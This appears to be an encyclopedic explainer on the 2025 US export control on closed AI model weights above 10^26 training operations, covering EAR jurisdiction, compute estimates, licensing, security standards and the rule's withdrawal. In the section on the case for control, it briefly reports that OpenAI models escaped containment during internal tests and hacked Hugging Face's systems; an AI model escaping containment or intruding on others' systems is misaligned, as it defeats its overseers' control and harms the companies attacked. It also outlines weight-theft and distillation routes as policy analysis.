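# The US export control on closed AI model weights above 10^26 operations and its withdrawal

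## Export controls, model weights and the 10^26 figure

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put AI model weights under export control for the first time. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. It was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a long regulation mostly about advanced chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Four months later the department announced it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed the weights control.

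### How US export control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), grants or refuses licences, and pursues violators.

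An exporter has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR" and, if so, whether the particular transaction needs a licence. Many items that are subject to the EAR need no licence.

Jurisdiction is broad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, it extends to:

- everything located in the United States;
- everything of US origin, wherever it now sits;
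- foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 10 or 25 percent by value, depending on the destination;
- certain foreign products made with US technology.

Whether an item needs a licence then depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS classifies items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for model weights was 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology (A would be equipment and D software). Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and usually do not need a licence.

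BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

If a transaction needs a licence, the exporter applies, and BIS decides together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS usually announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or review applications case by case. A *licence exception* is a standing permission to ship without applying, provided the exporter meets its conditions. For foreign-made items, BIS may also notify a particular person or firm that an item falls under the EAR and needs a licence. The notice may be oral if a written one follows within two working days.

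"Export" covers much more than shipping goods. If a California company sends a controlled technical file to a server in Ireland, that is an export. Sending the file on from Ireland to Brazil is a *reexport*, and the EAR still apply. Giving it to a different company within Ireland is an *in-country transfer*. If the California company shows the file to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, that is a *deemed export* to Brazil, even though the file hasn't left the office.

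The deemed-export rule, which treats releasing an item to a foreign person in the United States as an export, applies to technology and source code but not to compiled programs. BIS classed model weights as technology (the E in 4E091), so the deemed-export rule covered them, although the 2025 rule exempted most employees of US and allied companies. Moving an unclassified file under strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, so long as nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. But anyone who knowingly passes on the means of decrypting it needs the same authorisation as for exporting the file itself.

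*Foreign direct product rules* extend US jurisdiction furthest. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory on machines derived from US technology can be subject to the EAR even if it contains nothing American and its buyer has never dealt with an American company. For the EAR to apply, the chip, the machines and the destination or buyer must all match what BIS has specified. In January 2025 BIS applied this reasoning to AI models, treating a data centre abroad full of controlled chips like the factory and the weights trained there like the chip.

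### Why control weights as well as code and chips

BIS based its argument on how developers build a model. They first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it as code. At that point the model produces nonsense. Training then feeds it large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. BIS noted that the architecture and supporting code are often public, and that where they are not, a competitor may find it much easier to reverse-engineer them than to train new weights. The weights are the expensive part of the model, so controlling the code would achieve little.

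BIS has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls limit who can produce weights, but they do much less to stop someone who obtains finished weights from using them, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

Weights are also unusually easy to move. A model with 405 billion parameters (learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, occupies about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A chip smuggler has to move every chip, but a single stolen file of weights can be copied any number of times. BIS based much of its case on the argument that after a single diversion, it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading around the world. It added that developers build safeguards into their products, such as refusals to help with biological weapons, and that a person with direct access to the weights can remove those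 safeguards more easily.

Chip controls still serve a purpose. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights needs capable hardware to run the model, and a lot of it to serve many users or run many copies at once.

### Closed and open weights in law

Developers keep the weights of closed-weight models private and sell access to the model, while they publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download. This commercial choice largely determines how export law treats the weights.

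The reason is a general exclusion that long predates the AI rule. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. Published technology is not subject to the EAR, so it does not require an EAR licence.

A company that sends its weights privately to one customer in Brazil may need a licence, but it needs none to post the same file on the internet, where the Brazilian customer and the Chinese military can both download it. The exclusion for published information exists to keep the government from licensing books, lectures and scientific papers, not because published material was found to be harmless. It also covers open weights because they are information that someone has made public.

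The exclusion for published material has exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further criteria, and certain files for making firearms stay under it if they are ready to load into a machine tool. BIS has made exceptions where it thought publication dangerous enough, which suggests that it could try to write one for open weights. In 2025 it chose not to, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", partly because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

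### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer spends on training a model. For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

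Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a good test case because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta trained Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38 percent of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The weights control did not cover Llama 3.1, both because the model was below the threshold and because its weights were public.

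A developer with 25,000 chips would need about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic working rate for a leading AI chip of 2024. Together the chips would perform 10^19 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 would take ten million seconds.

The formula covers the main training run. Later training adds to the total, and the 2025 rule counted it.

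### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 figure entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government how it was conducting and securing the training, who held the weights and how they were protected, and what safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set new ones.

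The order did not require anyone to get permission, but in January 2025 BIS used the same number as the threshold for a licence requirement. A badly placed reporting threshold creates paperwork for some companies and lets others avoid disclosure, whereas a badly placed licensing threshold can stop a company from putting its own product on its own servers abroad. BIS therefore had to justify the number afresh.

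BIS measured compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research in which models improve as parameters, data and compute grow. Compute is also convenient to regulate, because developers fix a compute budget before training and so know in advance whether they will exceed a threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights of models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been useless. Government experts also expected models at 10^26 to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

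BIS supported the use of compute as a proxy for capability by describing a consensus that more compute goes with better performance, given a fixed model architecture. But as architectures and training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and committed to considering them.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register. The rule remained in place because its authority came from the 2018 Act. Its definition of model weights, which BIS had taken from the revoked order, also remained.

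### Why remote use did not count as an export

A foreign company can use advanced chips or a powerful model without possessing either, by renting the chips in someone else's data centre or sending questions to the model over the internet. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS held that this kind of use is not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) set out its position in an advisory opinion, a letter answering one enquirer's questions. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the EAR. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter of any data that a customer produced on its machines and then sent abroad.

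Despite the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions would be exporting them. Separate rules also forbade Americans from providing, without a licence, any service they knew would directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere, or a missile programme in certain countries. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability that the service would do so, but a provider that could not see what its customers were running would seldom have that awareness.

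Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) gave the same answer for software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, and no software crosses the border. BIS allowed that there might be an export of *technology* in such a case, but did not elaborate.

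When a user in Beijing queries a chatbot running on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia, so nobody has exported them. The AI Diffusion Rule did not change that reasoning, and BIS presented continued access through apps and programming interfaces as an advantage of controlling only where the weights are. A company could offer the full abilities of a model to customers in a country to which it could not send the weights. Whether this is a sensible compromise or a loophole depends on which danger one has in mind. Someone with remote access cannot remove the safeguards or keep the model after the developer closes the account, but can still use it to cause harm until then.

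The two opinions were letters about particular facts, not regulations, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Companies still relied on them for years. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, says the November 2026 rule materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

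### Five dates

- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule on the 15th, with most compliance due from 15 May.
- May 2025: On the 13th, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule. The text stays in the regulations.
- May 2026: On the 12th, GAO concludes that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.
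- June 2026: On the 12th, the department uses export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models, as the legal publication Lawfare recounted in October.
- November 2026: On the 19th, BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts large-scale remote access to advanced chips by companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. ECCN 4E091 disappears from the control list, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted the same day in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

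## What the January 2025 rule required

The weights control consisted of a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, and provisions elsewhere in the EAR that determined who needed a licence and who was likely to get one. BIS explained the rule in a preamble, printed before the legal text in the Federal Register. The preamble conflicts with the legal text in several places, where the legal text governs and the preamble is at most a guide to interpreting it.

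### Counting parameters and operations

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined parameters as any value learned during training. This includes weights and biases (constants that a network adds to its sums), but not the model's code or training data.

The total includes the mathematical operations in pre-training, which is the main training run, and in all later training, such as fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model a little further for a particular task. It excludes collecting and sorting the data. To show developers how to calculate the total, BIS worked through an example using a simple network layer and arrived at the same rule of thumb that puts Llama 3.1 at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

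The rule also covered synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data toward the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well. Different versions of one model counted as a single model, and no operation counted twice.

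A company might train a large closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then train a small one with 10^24, mostly on text the large model generated. This is a common way to give a small model much of a large one's ability. The small model's own training used only 1 percent of the threshold, but the rule added the large model's operations to its total. It therefore counted as slightly more than 2 × 10^26, and its weights also needed an export licence. Without this provision, the company could have exported much of the large model's ability without a licence by exporting the small model.

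The provision would have required a developer that trained heavily on the output of another company's chatbot to count that company's training operations. This would have been difficult because few companies publish that number.

### Who needed a licence

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country, or to transfer them to someone else within a foreign country. A separate anti-terrorism control covered Iran, Syria and North Korea.

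How the rule applied depended largely on a list of 19 places (the "listed countries" below) where BIS saw a low risk of diversion: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. BIS usually classified a subsidiary by its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the group, so the Dublin office of a Brazilian bank counted as Brazilian.

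Under § 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial of a licence application if the end user or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed countries. The regulation states no policy for other end users, but BIS said in the preamble that it would presume approval for listed countries. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in its alert *The Parting Blow*, interprets the policy as approval for those countries and the companies based there, and denial everywhere else.

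The rule's drafting makes the review policy for weights needlessly hard to find. The provision on weights trained abroad cites § 742.6(b)(10), which is the review policy for chips and includes country caps measured in computing capacity, a unit that makes no sense for weights. One passage of the preamble instead cites § 742.6(a)(12) and applies the presumption of denial to every application.

A US company that wanted to put weights in its own data centre in Shanghai needed a licence, and no exception was available for China. Under the regulation, the presumption of denial depended on where the end user was headquartered, so it would not have applied to this company. The preamble instead based the presumption on the destination, which would have made it apply. BIS would have been very unlikely to approve the application in either case.

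Deemed exports also needed a licence, unless the recipient was a "permanent regular employee" of a company from a listed country. The exemption depended on employer, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a California lab could work directly with the weights without a licence, but a visiting researcher from Brazil could not. In the preamble, BIS describes the exemption more broadly than the legal text does, as covering "persons employed by" such companies. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* follows the narrower wording.

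### Weights trained outside the United States

Weights trained in the United States fall under the EAR automatically. For weights trained elsewhere, BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l). It applied if:

- the weights met the description in ECCN 4E091;
- a "plant" outside the United States had produced them;
- the plant, or a "major component" of it, was itself subject to the EAR and fell under one of nine entries for advanced chips and the equipment containing them.

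The plant here is a data centre, and BIS explained in the preamble that chips and servers count as its major components. The rule applied to weights sent anywhere in the world.

Jurisdiction therefore passed along a chain. Suppose a company installs Taiwanese-made AI chips that are already under the EAR in a data centre in Norway. The data centre now has a controlled major component, so a large enough closed model trained there comes under the EAR too. (In the same rule BIS extended its claim over such chips from shipments to certain groups of countries to shipments anywhere.)

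The weights stayed under the EAR after later changes such as fine-tuning or quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each number with fewer bits. This applied even if the developer made the changes on uncontrolled hardware.

A model could be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. For example, a developer that trained a model in Norway and left it there would have exported nothing. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, concluded in its alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that few closed-weight models would escape the new licensing requirements, since almost all advanced chips depend on US technology. The firm also doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the US claim of jurisdiction or submit to it.

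### Published weights and the moving line

BIS excluded all published weights from the control, however much compute was used to train them. It also excluded closed models that the preamble describes as less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one is free to download.

The legal test, in Note 2 to ECCN 4E091, is based on how many operations a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", using the "most efficient 'published' methods" of training. The control excludes a closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

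If C is the closed model's training compute and L is the number that Note 2 describes, the control applied when

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ L

Note 2 had no effect while L was below 10^26, but once open models improved enough to push L above that, L became the threshold.

The test depended on the number of operations used to train a closed model, not on the model's capability. An unusually efficient developer could have used fewer than L operations to train a closed model better than any open one, and exported it without a licence. An inefficient developer would still have needed a licence to export a mediocre model if training it took more than L operations.

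L can be higher or lower than the compute spent on the best open model. Suppose a developer publishes weights that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train but keeps its efficient training techniques secret. If matching that model by published methods took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have risen to 1.5 × 10^26, even though no open model had reached 10^26. If a developer instead spent 3 × 10^26 operations on an open model that others could match with 1.2 × 10^26, L would be 1.2 × 10^26.

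Published methods improve over time, which on its own would make L fall. BIS therefore added that "the number of 'operations' needed should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so L could rise as better open models appeared but could not fall. Otherwise, each new technique could have brought some closed models back under control, perhaps after copies of them had already gone abroad.

Applying the rule would have required working out L, but BIS did not name a single benchmark for doing so. A developer could classify its own model only by relying on BIS guidance or on any technical opinion published by the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (a Commerce Department body that tests models). Otherwise it had to ask BIS to classify the model. The rule set no schedule for raising the 10^26 threshold, although Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time.

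### Further training of an open model

Many companies train an open model further on their own data and keep the resulting model closed. If the original was large enough, the total training compute could be above 10^26 operations. Note 1 to the entry kept most such models out of the control. It excluded any model derived from a published one unless the additional training was "more than 2.5 × 10^25 'operations'" or "more than 25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.

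This is a generous allowance for ordinary fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Even a model that exceeded it was not controlled unless its total compute reached the threshold. For example, adding 5 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 would have produced a model at 8.8 × 10^25, which would not have required a licence.

The 25 percent figure is ambiguous because the entry has two notes numbered 2. One is a technical note that defines "operations" as all the training a model has had, and the other sets L. Perkins Coie uses the first and reads the allowance as 25 percent of total training operations. Under the second, it would be 25 percent of L. Both readings fit the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25, which is a quarter of 10^26, but they can give opposite answers for a model well above the threshold.

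### Storing weights abroad

Only one licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) in § 740.27, was available for 4E091 weights. It allowed a developer to send weights abroad without applying to BIS if the recipient belonged to a corporate group from a listed country, was located outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The exception required a signed certification from the recipient for chips but not for weights.

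The security standards are in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's supplement for data centres seeking trusted status. Paragraph 14 covers the building and its systems. The facility had to meet the US government's catalogue of security controls at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest certification for cloud services that federal agencies use. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

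To prevent theft over the network, paragraph 15 required the operator to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. The operator also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the rate at which each interface needed to send out data to function, and enforce that rate as a limit. If the limit was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning, and the operator had to secure it against extraction.

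That second requirement would have applied to most commercial services. Copying an 810-gigabyte file in six months requires a transfer rate of about 51 kilobytes a second. A chatbot produces that much text in about 250 simultaneous conversations, assuming 50 tokens a second in each and about four bytes a token.

Paragraph 18, on staff, required the operator to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for an organisation on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. People who had worked for ordinary companies from those places needed extra vetting. The operator also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

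BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months after the main deadline of 15 May 2025. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) applies the later deadline to weights exported under the exception as well as to trusted data centres, though it gives the date as 25 January. Until then, a developer could have used the exception without meeting the standards. A developer that kept every copy in the United States and did not seek trusted status had no new security duties, although weights can be stolen from servers in the United States as well as from servers abroad.

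### Online access and red flag 28

BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface. In its conditions for trusted data centres abroad, BIS confirmed that the centres could offer customers access to models and rent out computing power for running them. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

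Renting out computing power to *train* a large model was different, because the customer ends up with a file of weights. BIS addressed this with red flag 28. Red flags are warning signs in BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance that an exporter is supposed to investigate before going ahead. This one applied to a company providing computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a customer with its own or its ultimate parent's headquarters outside the listed countries.

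Suppose the Texas subsidiary of an Indian company rents chips in Virginia and trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Giving the finished weights to the subsidiary is not itself an export, because the transfer happens within the United States, but the subsidiary could then easily send them to its parent. BIS considered this a substantial risk and warned that if the subsidiary did so without a licence, the cloud provider would have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

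This was a marked change from the 2009 advisory opinion, under which the provider was not the exporter, but it did not forbid the training or require the provider to inspect its customers' work. The Texas subsidiary's permanent staff could have worked with the weights without deemed-export licences, because that exemption applied if either the employer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a listed country. Indian engineers visiting from the parent company would have needed licences.

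The rule restricted training more firmly outside the United States. Trusted data centres needed permission from BIS to train a 4E091 model for a customer from outside the listed countries, or to train one for any customer at a location outside those countries. They could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model using up to 25 percent of its original training operations. Buyers that received chips under the AIA exception had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for training 4E091 models.

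### The chip rules

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule concerned chips. BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with different terms for three groups of countries. Under the AIA licence exception, companies from listed countries could mostly keep buying chips for use in those countries. BIS kept its presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau. Gibson Dunn's list of D:5 countries includes China, Russia, Iran and Cyprus, but not Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. All remaining countries, including Poland and India, faced caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, has a TPP of about 16,000. A company in this group could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.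 BIS would presume approval of larger orders until the country as a whole had received 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and deny them after that. A country whose government gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice as much.

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users, the trusted status mentioned above. A company from a listed country could get a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. US companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from other countries outside D:5 and Macau needed a separate authorisation for each country, each with its own allowance, which rose from 633 million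 TPP in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027 (roughly 40,000 to 320,000 H100s). BIS set these allowances so that the resulting clusters would be about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. Chips bought this way did not count towards the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

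### Five cases

The following cases are invented. They all assume that BIS was enforcing the full rule, including the security standards. The first two also assume that no open model had yet raised the threshold above 10^26 operations.

If a US developer stores a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on its own servers in Ireland, copying the weights there is an export that would normally require a licence. The developer does not have to apply to BIS for one, however, because the AIA exception applies when the recipient is part of a US company and the location is permitted, as Ireland is.

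It is less clear whether the Irish facility has to meet the security standards. The legal text requires it to. The general authorisation in § 740.27(a) covers chips and their associated software and technology, but not weights. Weights qualify only under paragraph (a)(3), which requires the standards wherever the facility is. The preamble suggests otherwise, because BIS describes the exception in one part as simply covering recipients in listed countries, and elsewhere presents the standards as protection for storage in riskier places. A cautious developer would meet the standards in Ireland too.

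*The same developer stores the same model in the United Arab Emirates.* If it uses its own data centre, the exception still applies, and in this case the security standards clearly apply too. The developer could serve Emirati customers over the internet from that data centre, but it would need a licence to give an Emirati company a copy of the weights, and BIS would presumably deny it.

It is less clear whether the developer could keep the weights on servers rented from an Emirati cloud company. The exception depends on which entity is "obtaining" the weights, and BIS did not define the word. BIS wrote a clearer test for validated end users, which required a storage facility outside the listed countries to have an owner or operator from a listed country. An Emirati-owned facility with a US operator would meet that test.

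Suppose a developer has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and someone publishes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26. The closed model probably no longer needs a licence, but this is not certain, because Note 2 refers to L, the compute needed to match the open model by the best published methods. If the open model's developer was about as efficient as those methods allow, L is close to 3 × 10^26 and the closed model needs no licence. If published methods could have produced an equally good model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, L is 1.2 × 10^26 and the control still applies. The closed model is exempt if L is above 1.5 × 10^26, which means the open model's developer used less than twice the compute it needed.

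The developer would want guidance or a classification from BIS before relying on this. It would not matter if the closed model outscored the open one on every benchmark.

A company might download that open model, train it further on private data using 10^24 operations, and keep the result closed. The additional training is far below the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the company needs no licence to send the weights anywhere, at least under ECCN 4E091.

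If the company uses 6 × 10^25 additional operations, whether it needs a licence may depend on the two notes numbered 2. The model's total is now 3.6 × 10^26. Perkins Coie reads the allowance as a quarter of that total, 9 × 10^25, which would keep the model outside the control. If the allowance is instead a quarter of L, and L is 1.2 × 10^26, it is only 3 × 10^25. The company would then need a licence, because it has exceeded the allowance and the model's total is above L.

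*A French developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Sweden, on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan.* Assume again that L is below 2 × 10^26. The weights come under the EAR because the chips themselves are subject to the EAR and fall under one of the nine entries, not because the chips were designed in the United States. The developer doesn't have to do anything to keep the weights in Sweden. Copying them to its own servers in Paris is a reexport, which the AIA exception covers on the same conditions as in the Irish case. To send them to a Brazilian bank, the developer needs a US government licence, with a presumption of denial, even though no American company is involved.

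An Indian developer in the same position would have been much worse off. It could not have used the exception even to move the weights to its own servers in Singapore, or to transfer them to another Indian company within India. It could, however, have published them online without a licence.

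## The case for controlling weights

BIS argued that advanced AI models can help people make weapons, break into computers and spy on whole populations. It reasoned that anyone who steals a model's weights gains those abilities without paying for the training, that every copy abroad is another that could be stolen, and that chip controls don't stop anyone from copying a finished model. In its view, officials could use training compute to identify the dangerous models before their weights left the country.

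In January 2025, much of this was a forecast. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Frazier, Heim and colleagues discussed the control that week on the Lawfare podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

### What a model could do in the wrong hands

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took its list of threats from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had assessed in February 2024 that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. For chemical and biological weapons, BIS said that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and then troubleshoot them, so that an amateur could produce a weapon cheaply.

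Test results from the time were more modest. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reported that the company's newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, but a footnote added that it still made several critical errors, which limited how much it could help. A sceptic could fairly have said that BIS wanted to require export licences because of a danger nobody had yet demonstrated.

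The evidence is now much stronger for hacking. In July 2026 Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported that OpenAI models had escaped containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion was real, though no criminal or foreign government was directing the models.

BIS answered sceptics that waiting for proof would defeat the purpose, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. It wanted the weights of each new generation of models to spread in stages, leaving time to study the risks and develop safeguards first. The control's design fits this argument for delay, since it stopped covering a closed model once open models had caught up.

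The harm from stolen weights depends on who steals them. Governments are the attackers best able to do so, and a government that wants weapons scientists can usually hire some. It would gain more from using a stolen model in cyber operations, military planning and surveillance than in weapons research. BIS's example was a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights and permanently keeps the model's full abilities, but such a group would probably get the weights only if the original thief leaked the file or passed it on.

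### Stealing a model instead of training one

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives the fullest support for BIS's view of theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report first compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens with GPT-4 before spending what OpenAI spent on training.

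A thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

One objection is that stealing a model's weights doesn't give the thief the know-how to build the next model. A government trying to catch up with US developers might prefer to steal that know-how, which ECCN 4E091 did not cover. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, identifies 44 ways to steal it. The know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

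RAND's earlier report offers a good reply, which is that weights are easier to protect than architectures. An engineer can leave with an architecture by remembering it, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an unusual transfer is easier to notice. Few people need access to the whole file, because most uses can go through an interface that answers queries without releasing it. A copy of the weights from one point in time is also enough for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon today can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

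*Distillation* is a harder problem for the control. A developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. In 2024, RAND listed distillation among 38 attack routes, and most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. That uncertainty has since shrunk. According to Just Security, disclosures in February 2026 documented Chinese distillation of US models on an industrial scale. Distillation doesn't require exporting or stealing the weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule deliberately left remote access open.

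Defenders can answer that distillation yields only an imitation, whereas stolen weights are the model itself, and that a developer can close accounts used for distillation. That answer is decent if the worry is a terrorist using a model to learn about weapons, but much weaker if the aim is to preserve a lead over Chinese developers, because a good imitation also narrows the lead.

### Copies in allied countries

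BIS claimed that exporting weights anywhere raises the risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It thought the risk was greatest for the newest and largest models.

Several of the attack routes RAND describes fit this claim. Attackers can look for extra copies with weaker protection than the original, bribe or extort staff, or get physical access to machines. RAND also warned that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services are willing to act against organisations on their own soil. Even if a developer brings its best security team's procedures to a new country, it has no say in who runs the police there.

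RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers before somebody posted them online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. The leaks are some direct evidence that each additional holder adds risk, but they don't show that sending weights across a border does. Both models were also far below the threshold.

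An obvious objection is that a hacker can reach a server in Virginia as easily as one in Ireland. Lennart Heim, who studied computing power and AI policy at RAND and broadly supported the rule, raised this objection in the discussion with Frazier and colleagues. He said that thieves usually take data by hacking, not by physically stealing hard drives from a data centre. US developers train and run most of their models in the United States, where an export rule sets no security standards. BIS had used its existing powers, which cover only exports, and Heim concluded that the United States needed domestic standards as well.

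It is uncertain whether the standards abroad would have stopped a determined government. RAND pointed to breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Its experts largely agreed on what ordinary criminals can do but disagreed much more about the most capable states. RAND thought its estimates might well be too low, since most operations by such states never become public. There is plenty of evidence that states can break into well-defended organisations, but it was a prediction that they would steal frontier weights from a foreign data centre.

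### From smuggled chips to copied weights

The chip controls and the weights control were meant to support each other. But the better the chip controls work, the more attractive stealing a finished model becomes, because it is worth more to someone who cannot train one.

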